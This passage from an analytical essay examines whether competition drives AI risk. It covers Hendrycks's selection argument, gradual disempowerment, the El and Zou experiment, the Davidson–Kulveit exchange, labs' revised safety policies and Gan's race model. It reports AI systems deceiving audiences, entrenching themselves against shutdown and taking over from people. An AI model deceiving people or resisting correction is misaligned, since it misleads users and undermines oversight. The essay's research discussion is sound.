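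Hendrycks then argues that selection favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others. Such behaviour needs no bad intention. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out. Similarly, suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some profitable illegal ones. Or suppose a company can easily switch off one AI system but has built another into its daily operations. The second is more likely to be running a year later, even if nobody designed it to resist shutdown.

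Hendrycks acknowledges that cooperation also evolves. Vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, and a bee will die defending relatives in its hive. But animals mostly cooperate with relatives or with others who can repay them. Hendrycks expects these mechanisms to help AI systems cooperate with one another but to do little for people, who will have less and less to offer in return.

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption about which traits will succeed. Hendrycks lists usefulness to the customer among the traits that help an AI system spread, and notes that regulations affect which car designs do well. The agent told not to get caught has an advantage only where the authorities detect few crimes or where, as he specifies, the fines do not exceed the profits. If companies were fully liable for what their agents did, many would pay extra for a law-abiding agent. Lewontin's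 conditions would still hold, but selection would favour caution, so political-economy writers would ask who keeps the fines low.

Another objection is that people choose which AI systems to copy, so the process resembles dog breeding more than natural selection. Hendrycks replies that a breeder under competitive pressure selects whatever keeps the breeder competitive. As evidence, he cites developers' move from programs with rules that people could read, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, to systems like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and plays better but is much harder to understand. The history does show that developers tend to choose performance over transparency. But Google owned DeepMind, which built AlphaZero, and a team with such a wealthy owner could probably have survived with a weaker chess program. Hendrycks's reply works only if developers have little discretion, and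 that has to be shown separately for each case.

His remedies include safety research, regulation modelled on aviation, and agreements between countries to reduce competition. He also suggests a coalition of AI systems that would restrain any member trying to dominate, but warns that it would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined. He opens with a story he considers highly improbable, in which everything goes well because a trustworthy laboratory called OpenMind dominates AI as Google dominates search. Competition causes no harm in the story because there is so little of it, but everyone depends on the good character of one company.

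### How fast selection works

Hendrycks writes that once the three conditions hold, the remaining question is how intense the selection will be. He expects it to be strongest when AI systems adapt quickly, when there are many different systems, and when companies or countries compete hard. He doesn't quantify these effects.

Suppose careful firms, which keep people in charge of important decisions, hold 90 per cent of a market and grow by 5 per cent a year. Their rivals hold the other 10 per cent, delegate those decisions to AI and grow by 10 per cent. The careful firms start out nine times as large, so the two groups will be equal after *t* years, where

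9 × 1.05^*t* = 1.10^*t*, which gives *t* = ln 9 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 47.

If the rivals grow twice as fast as the careful firms, at 10 per cent a year, they take about 47 years to reach half the market. If they grow by 30 per cent a year, they take about 10. If they grow by 10 per cent, but each year firms with a tenth of the careful group's sales start to copy them, the rivals reach half the market in about 5 years.

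| Rivals' annual growth | Careful firms that switch each year | Years until the groups are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 47 |
| 30% | none | 10 |
| 10% | one in ten | 5 |

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the central equation for the evolution of traits, separates the two processes. Let *z* be 1 for a careful firm and 0 for any other, and let *w* be the factor by which a firm grows in a year. The average of *z*, weighted by the firms' size, is the careful firms' share of the market. It changes each year by

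Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) ÷ *w̄*,

where *w̄* is average growth and Δ*z* is the change within a firm. The first term measures the effect of careful firms growing more slowly, and the second measures the effect of firms changing their ways. In the first year of the example with copying, slower growth takes 0.4 percentage points from the careful share and copying takes about 9. Most of the change is an incentive effect, as it was for the concrete plants that became more productive under competition without being replaced.

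In the slowest case, the careful firms have grown to about ten times their original size by the time their rivals catch up. They have lost market share but still exist, and at any point in those 47 years a new law or a scandal could change which firms grow faster. Selection is therefore a weak excuse for a firm that would lose only a few percentage points of growth by being careful.

Real markets can be much harsher. If total sales are fixed, a rival grows by taking revenue from the careful firm. Investors may also withdraw their money long before customers leave, because they expect the fast-growing firm to win. Software can spread faster than factories or staff, since copying a program costs almost nothing. Hendrycks expects AI generations to be far shorter than human ones, perhaps only minutes long. Selection among AI systems could then be rapid even if selection among the companies that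 own them remained slow.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, applied similar reasoning to whole societies. They set out to show that people could permanently lose control of their future without a sudden leap in AI abilities and without any AI system plotting to take over. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
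2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human work. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of the economy and consumer spending about 70 per cent.
3. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Employers can easily replace strikers, and people without wages have less to spend.
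4. Some markets already reward harm to people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, because money buys political influence and political influence brings in more money.
6. If all the systems drift in the same direction, people may lose the ability to direct resources, and eventually even to meet their basic needs.

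Competition matters most in the third step. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to make slower and worse decisions than companies that let AI decide. They also expect investors to prefer businesses that can copy their workers by using more computing power, and people to stop training for jobs they think AI will take, which makes AI more necessary. Throughout society, they write, "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." They don't estimate how long this would take, and the arithmetic above shows how much depends on the timing.

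One pressure they describe comes from the law. An employer must pay social security contributions and at least the minimum wage for a human worker, but owes almost nothing comparable for an AI system. A common rule that taxed both alike would remove that part of AI's advantage.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a feedback loop that AI Now's researchers would recognise. Companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to influence governments and public opinion to support it. If they succeed, they can replace more people and earn more money to spend on influence. A state that depends on taxes on AI profits then has less reason to listen to its citizens, as Drago and Laine argue about the intelligence curse. AI Now's account ends with a few firms in control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the firms' owners could lose control too, as AI systems make more of the decisions.

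The loop is hard to reconcile with the claim that firms have no choice. A company powerful enough to remove a law that protects workers is probably powerful enough to support one. It may be unable to stop automating on its own, but it is harder to argue that it must lobby against the law to survive, unless the law would put it at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. Automation itself doesn't require competition either. A monopolist would also replace its staff if AI were cheaper, because it would keep the savings. But competition is needed to explain why owners who disliked the result could not stop.

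Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks, like the careful firms in the example. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. The first outcome could follow from present trends without anyone feeling poorer, which would make it hard to oppose. The second depends on the stronger assumption that governments would let it continue while their citizens went hungry.

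### An experiment in winning approval

El and Zou (2025) tested a small part of this reasoning on language models in *Moloch's Bargain*, a title that borrows from Alexander's essay. They asked whether training a model to win customers, votes or attention would also make it more deceptive.

The researchers used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task, the researchers trained the models on 1,024 items and tested them on another 1,024. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each member read two messages, commented on them and chose one.

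El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to reproduce the message most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that led to it, and discarded the losing message. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the new messages for harmful content. The instructions had told the models to stay truthful.

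The table shows how far each trained model's success rate rose above 50 per cent when it competed with its untrained version, and the relative change in harmful messages.

| Task | Model and method | Gain (points) | Change in harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | misrepresentation +57% |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | misrepresentation +40% |
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | misrepresentation +6% |
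| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | misrepresentation +14% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | disinformation +22%, populism +13% |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 3.0 | disinformation +27%, populism +12% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.2 | disinformation +26%, populism +6% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | disinformation +26%, populism +9% |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.4 | disinformation +139%, unsafe encouragement +6% |
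| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | disinformation +189%, unsafe encouragement +16% |
| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.8 | disinformation −15%, unsafe encouragement +27% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | disinformation −29%, unsafe encouragement +40% |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. In one sales pitch for a watch case, for example, the model trained with text feedback made up the claim that the case was silicone. Both exceptions were for Llama on social media, where disinformation fell even though the model became more popular.

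The study's best-known figures, which appear in its abstract, pair some gains with harms from a different model or training method. For sales, El and Zou pair Llama's gain of 6.3 points under rejection fine-tuning with the 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation under text feedback. For elections, they pair a gain by Llama with harms from Qwen. Only their social media figures come from a single model and method.

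The sales results weaken the idea that models sell more by misrepresenting more. Qwen's misrepresentation rose most when its sales hardly improved, while Llama's sales rose much more with a smaller relative increase in misrepresentation. Some of the large percentage increases also start from low rates. Qwen's 57 per cent increase was a rise from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent of pitches, or about five more in 1,024. Its disinformation on social media is more worrying, since text feedback raised it from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts.

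When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income, the trained models again became more popular. Misrepresentation and populism also rose, but on average election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. A model can therefore win approval without every kind of harm increasing, and the results depend on the audience.

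The researchers also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one from Llama trained with text feedback and one from the untrained model. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly the share the simulated audience had predicted. This is good evidence that the trained model is more persuasive to people, but it doesn't show that deception was the cause, because the trained pitches could also have been clearer or livelier.

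The study provides less evidence about competition than its title suggests. Every choice was between two messages, and El and Zou never varied the number of rivals. During training, both messages came from the same model. A monopolist could do the same by showing customers two versions of an advertisement and keeping the more successful one. A social network with no close competitor still earns more when its users stay longer.

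The experiment demonstrates selection among messages inside a single company. The drafts varied, the audience decided which succeeded, and training preserved the winners, which meets Lewontin's three conditions. But no careful company lost customers to a careless one. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare a seller without rivals, whose customers could only buy or decline, with sellers facing two, five or ten rivals. If misrepresentation rose with the number of rivals, that would support the competitive-selection explanation. If it was just as common without rivals, the cause would be the pursuit of approval, though competition might still strengthen firms' motive to pursue it.

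When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the system rejected the job because it involved election content. They could still train Qwen and Llama for the same purpose. As competitive selection predicts, OpenAI's restraint did not remove the ability from the market. But the substitutes existed because two very large companies, Alibaba and Meta, had chosen to release their models, and nothing in the study indicates that OpenAI lost much by refusing.

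### The missing opposition

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He considers them technologically deterministic, and says they include feedback that makes matters worse, such as profits that buy political influence, but leave out feedback that could slow the process. *Gradual Disempowerment* does discuss revolt, but only briefly, and assumes that AI-equipped security forces would contain any uprising.

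Jedlička's precedents are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers attacked threshing machines from 1830. The Luddites are a mixed precedent, because Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and the army defeated them. The farm labourers had more success. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Winter labour was cheap, so a farmer who gave up the machine lost little. This suggests that opposition works best when a technology gives its users little competitive advantage, which is also when selection is slow.

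A more recent example is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which won a contract that bars the major studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. The contract worked as a common rule, since no studio had to fear that another would gain by breaking it. The writers had the bargaining power to win this rule because the studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that this supports their second step, since a strike by people AI could fully replace would have no effect. If so, opposition has to come early, and Jedlička's objection is stronger for the next few years than for a fully automated economy.

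Jedlička also argues that people act on their expectations, which can change the outcome. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. The "social singularity" in his title is an abrupt change in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, perhaps before such AI exists. The idea also applies to races. A company that is sure its rivals will never slow down has no reason to slow down itself, and each rival can reason the same way. People who believe that restraint always fails are also less likely to campaign for a common rule.

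He adds that countries will not all follow the same path. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's government controls its companies more tightly, so either might limit automation that American firms would welcome. Such differences make the same decline everywhere less likely, but they do not fully answer Dafoe's version of the argument, in which countries that limit a useful technology may lose to those that do not.

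### Misalignment or concentrated power

Tom Davidson, lead author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, raised a different objection in the forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that the convincing versions of the story depend either on misaligned AI systems, which do not do what their owners want, or on a small group of people ending up with most of the power. He thought well-aligned AI could still leave every human powerless, but that this was about ten times less likely than either of the other two dangers.

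His main reason was that even if people stop earning wages, some will still own the companies, land and machines, and aligned AI systems could invest on their behalf. An owner can compete by telling an AI system to make as much money as possible and keeping the proceeds. Wealthy people would also remain the customers for films, news and ideas. Davidson therefore expected great inequality, with most people losing influence and a few keeping it.

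He was equally doubtful that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would compete until they themselves lost control. There are perhaps a few dozen such people, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. They also deal with one another repeatedly, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma players can punish a cheat in later rounds, which often makes cooperation stable. The process would be gradual, so the leaders would have time to respond.

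Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI systems do roughly what their developers want and approve of, he thought people could still lose power. Property exists only as long as a state enforces it, so owners with no other source of power would depend heavily on the state. Formal authority can also become empty, as in Britain, which collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Kulveit expected AI systems in ministries and large companies to serve the institution, and he thought the people nominally in charge already serve it more than they control it.

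Another commenter pointed out that Charles I went to war with Parliament and was beheaded, and that James II was overthrown. On this reading, the British monarchy is a better precedent for a violent takeover than for a gradual one. This history also counts against Davidson, because it shows that people with great wealth and legal authority can misjudge a threat and fail to coordinate against it.

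One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that Davidson had overlooked how losses of economic, cultural and political power reinforce one another. The co-author worried most that people would come to think it good to hand power to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson answered that this argument was better described as "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI", and he accepted it in that form.

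The co-author also thought that leaders might accept a bargain in which they stayed rich and powerful for a century before their AI systems took over. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the rest, since anyone who refused might lose power too soon to protect the future. Davidson replied that this story seemed to involve misalignment too, because if the AI were aligned, leaders could hand over to systems that represented their interests. The co-author disagreed. Their next objection, which relies most on competition, was that safe AI might exist but perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competitive pressure would stop people from using it.

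When Davidson tried to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, his argument also depended on competition. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, with hundreds of other firms adapting the companies' models. In this scenario, customers preferred AI systems that flattered them, so companies stopped offering ones that told unwelcome truths. He found the story coherent, though he doubted that things would go so far, partly because he expected power to be more concentrated, which would make coordination easier. But with fewer leading companies and governments, fewer people would also need to agree in order to seize power, and Davidson considers such a seizure the more serious danger.

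## Frontier AI companies and their safety commitments

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, have an unusually clear written record of how they respond to one another. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a policy on the safeguards that dangerous models would need. All three have since made part of that policy depend on what their rivals do. The two explanations differ on whether the companies could have kept their original promises and stayed competitive.

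### What the companies changed

| Company | Earlier policy | Later policy | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower | April 2025: OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | The rival's release would raise the risk for everyone and limit what OpenAI's safeguards could achieve |
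| Google DeepMind | May 2024: apply stronger safeguards as models reach dangerous levels of ability | February 2025: adopting the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Some safeguards do little for society unless all developers apply them |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind | February 2026: promise to delay only with a clear lead, or when all close competitors are careful | If one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace |

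OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to its clause on rivals' releases. The company must confirm that the rival's release has happened, announce any change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Two companies that both followed this rule could not lower each other's standards, because each would have to remain more careful than the other. But a third company with no such rule could lower the standard for both. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism almost at once.

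Anthropic's change was larger. Its 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its safety procedures. The October 2024 version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are all careful, and in either situation it could do so without falling behind. The policy contains no promise for the hardest case, a close race against a careless rival. Since April 2026 Anthropic has stated that it may pause in other circumstances too, and the July version of the policy adds that it would "strongly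 consider" doing so.

These promises may soon matter. They apply to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it already had. Whether Anthropic must delay will depend on its own assessment of its competitors.

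Anthropic (2026) gave competition as one reason, but also said that its tests for dangerous abilities were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strongest security measures might be impossible without government help. A company with no rivals would have had the same trouble with the tests. Political-economy writers would ask how far technology companies' lobbying had shaped the political climate. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

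Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones race ahead, had not yet arisen. Because the company was acting on an expectation, this is an incentive effect. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

### Models of a race

The best-known early model of an AI race is "Racing to the Precipice" (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by neglecting safety. More teams, or more hostility between them, can increase the danger. So can more information about one another's progress, because teams that know the race is close have the most reason to cut corners. The model does not represent time or a market, so it cannot be used to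 estimate how much of a real company's haste comes from competition.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. The danger of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, grows as AI becomes more capable and as progress speeds up, and it falls as safety knowledge accumulates.

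A catastrophe at any lab makes every lab worthless. If none occurs, every lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one also wins commercial leadership, a prize worth Π. Arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. In the main scenario, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Now suppose that a lab considers delaying by one more month. The delay costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate, because money is worth less when it comes later. The lab also becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs it a further κ(*N* − 1)π ÷ *N*. Here *N* is the number of labs, κ measures how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival, and π = Π ÷ (Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. But if one lab delays alone, the danger falls by only 1/*N* of what it would if all of them delayed. The lab therefore accepts the delay only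 if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the danger by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan calls this the lab's hurdle. With three labs, *r* = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, it is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. The percentages refer to cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly rates of danger. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so no lab's chance of winning the prize changes and the whole reduction in danger counts. The hurdle is then *r*, or 0.25 per cent.

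The 37 months in the table's third row and the 29 months in its sixth come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs racing, each counting in full the danger its research adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
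| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs racing, prize share 0.25 | 8.4% | 29 | 49% |
| Three labs racing, prize share 0.75 | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

The common rule is less of a halt than it looks, because computing power in the model doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06 per cent of a lab's computing power would be more than all the computing power it had at the start.

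Gan then estimates how much of the gap between 75 and 5.8 per cent comes from the contest for the prize, and how much from each lab ignoring the danger it imposes on the others. The contest's share depends on which cause Gan removes first, because their effects multiply. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap, while removing it second closes 39 per cent, an average of 65 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the corresponding figures are 69, 20 and 44 per cent. The contest is therefore the larger cause on average only in the more dangerous scenario.

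Gan acknowledges that all of these results rest on assumptions about a scenario. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and chose the value of κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain labs racing this fast despite so much danger, but it cannot show that the contest is that strong in reality.

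In Gan's model, impatience and disregard for other labs are enough to push research past the 50 per cent mark, even without a contest, when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates are not conditional on a fast takeoff, so the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model should be higher, but a company whose leaders believed the survey estimates would have reason to hurry even if there were no prize for speed.

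### Where power enters the model

The size of the prize is partly a political choice, because property law, taxes and market structure help determine how much more the winner gets than everyone else. In Gan's model, raising the prize's share of the industry's value from 0.25 to 0.75, with κ held fixed, raises the chance of catastrophe in a race from 49 to 81 per cent. An ordinary tax on profits would make no difference in the model, because it takes the same proportion of the prize as of every other business. A tax that fell mainly on the winner would slow the race, as would a rule that made it easy for customers to switch to a later AI model.

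Gan's result on open publication supports the same point. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late or not at all, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. But in the model, private ownership of discoveries is one reason labs race.

The common rule in the model maximises the labs' joint payoff, leaving out their customers and everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. Counting other people's deaths would favour going even slower, while counting the patients who would benefit from earlier medical discoveries would favour going faster. A political-economy writer could accept all of Gan's mathematics and still object to letting the companies choose the speed.

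In the model, restraint by one lab achieves little. If only one of the three labs adopts the 0.06 per cent share, its rivals cut their own research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, and this drop is 27 per cent of the one a common rule would produce. Gan expects little from voluntary agreements that do not limit speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026.

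Gan's model of the race, however, has no selection effect, because the number of labs is fixed and a careful lab finishes late but never runs out of money or closes. All the extra danger from racing therefore comes from incentive effects.

### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a rival in a race to develop technology. They recruited 338 people online to play in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a one-in-five chance of ending it. The player who had gone further won 100 units of the experiment's currency.

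Unsafe choices also paid more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If the players chose differently, the unsafe one earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. But at the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game.

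Both of the predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. If two players were level and had both just chosen safely, and one then switched to unsafe development, the odds that the other would do the same in the next round rose by about 80 per cent.

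The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafely and the rival safely, the estimates suggest that players in the lead were instead slightly more likely to take risks.

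The experiment shows that people copy a rival's recklessness even when they may suffer the consequences themselves. It can't show how much of the recklessness competition caused, because every participant had exactly one rival and nobody played alone. It also left out harm to third parties, which is the main concern about real AI companies.

### Who supplies the money

Frontier AI companies also answer to their investors. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a commercial arm that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and gave anything above the cap to the non-profit. Later investors made their funding conditional on changing this structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a $40 billion funding round in 2025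 and could have cut the round to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

OpenAI completed the change that October and removed the caps, which in Gan's terms increased the prize for its investors. The non-profit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also secured a condition that, on paper, still lets OpenAI put safety before returns. Directors should consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

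In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

These computing contracts make a long pause in training much harder, but not impossible. A company that stopped training new models could sell the spare computing power to its customers, and might even earn more for a while. But if rivals then released better models and the customers left, the company would still have to pay for the computing power. Anthropic itself gave up some discretion by signing the contracts. A defender of competitive selection would reply that it could not have stayed at the frontier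 without them. The political-economy explanation fits the suppliers' side of the contracts better, since one supplier, Google, owns part of Anthropic and also competes with it.

Investors' demands alone cannot explain the changes in safety policy. OpenAI adopted its clause about rivals while its non-profit still had full control and investors' returns were still capped. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which may legally weigh its mission against profit, and a trust with no financial stake elects some of its directors. Google DeepMind belongs to one of the world's most profitable companies. These three differently owned organisations made similar changes within about a year, which suggests a common cause such as competition. But all three needed enormous capital, and OpenAI's investors were already pressing it to restructure when it wrote the clause.

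### How much discretion the companies had

Google's behaviour before and after the release of ChatGPT is good evidence of how competitive pressure affects a rich company. Google demonstrated its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 but did not offer it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's managers treated it as an emergency. According to the New York Times, by January 2023 Google was planning to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept. It opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March.

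Google's parent company made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT had not noticeably reduced its search business, so Google could have waited to release a chatbot. A rich firm that drops its caution when a less careful rival appears would count against the political-economy explanation, and Google comes close to being such a case. But Google may have held back partly because a chatbot threatened the advertising on its search pages. If so, its earlier caution was a monopolist's effort to protect its main product, and competition removed the reason for delay as well as the caution.

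Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that autumn and became famous. Anthropic released Claude the following March. By waiting, it probably lost the chance to be first, but it still became one of OpenAI's main rivals.

Anthropic could also afford expensive safeguards. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protection against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and it later wrote that it had been able to do this alone and at reasonable cost. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, so the safeguards did not drive its customers away. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who often criticises the company, also credits it with some good decisions that carried a substantial cost.

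In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed likewise assigned the most responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. The study's definition of responsibility included both the ability and the obligation to address a risk.

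The companies therefore had considerable discretion over safeguards and over delays of a few months, so their clauses about rivals look more cautious than necessary, at least so far. It is much less certain that one of them could stop developing more capable models for a year or more, because no leading company has tried. Anthropic's spending commitments suggest that such a pause is becoming harder.

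### The other four questions

Adding competitors raises the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model, from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 with three and 81 with four. The effect of competition is harder to isolate in the historical record, because the number of capable companies grew while the models improved and politics changed. Competition also spread some safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's within months of its 2023 announcement, and some companies added filters against bioweapons. These measures were inexpensive enough to copy. Counting companies also overstates how widely power has spread, since Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

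Google and Anthropic both had chatbots they chose not to release, and OpenAI released one within months. Competitive selection predicts this, although OpenAI could do it partly because Microsoft had given it money and computing power. There is less reason to expect rivals to speed up when a company slows its research than when it holds back a product. In Gan's main scenario, rivals slow down slightly if one lab holds back a great deal. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up in response to slight restraint.

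Owners also lose from a race if it ends in a catastrophe that destroys their companies. We calculate from Gan's figures that each lab's expected payoff would be about 3.3 times as large under the common rule as in the race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Owners who doubt the danger therefore have much less reason to want a common rule, even before counting the profits they would make during the race. Several company leaders have asked for limits on the pace of development, as we would expect if competition had trapped them in the race. Lesser harms, such as fraud committed with an AI system, fall mostly on other people, so owners have less to gain from a rule to prevent them.

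California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic believes the companies' voluntary policies influenced those laws. The laws set common disclosure rules but do not restore the promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew. Public criticism has achieved less. After readers questioned the February 2026 policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but took on no new duty to do so. Governments have not yet set a binding limit on how fast all frontier companies may develop AI, so the clearest prediction of competitive selection remains untested.

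## Governments: the US–China race and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American politicians often cite competition with China as the reason not to regulate AI companies. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. If he is right, governments are as constrained by competition as companies say they themselves are, because a national law binds only one side of an international race. Otherwise, the race is mainly a convenient argument for companies that dislike regulation.

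The US government is also a customer of these companies. In 2026 it blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes.

### Rivalry as a constraint

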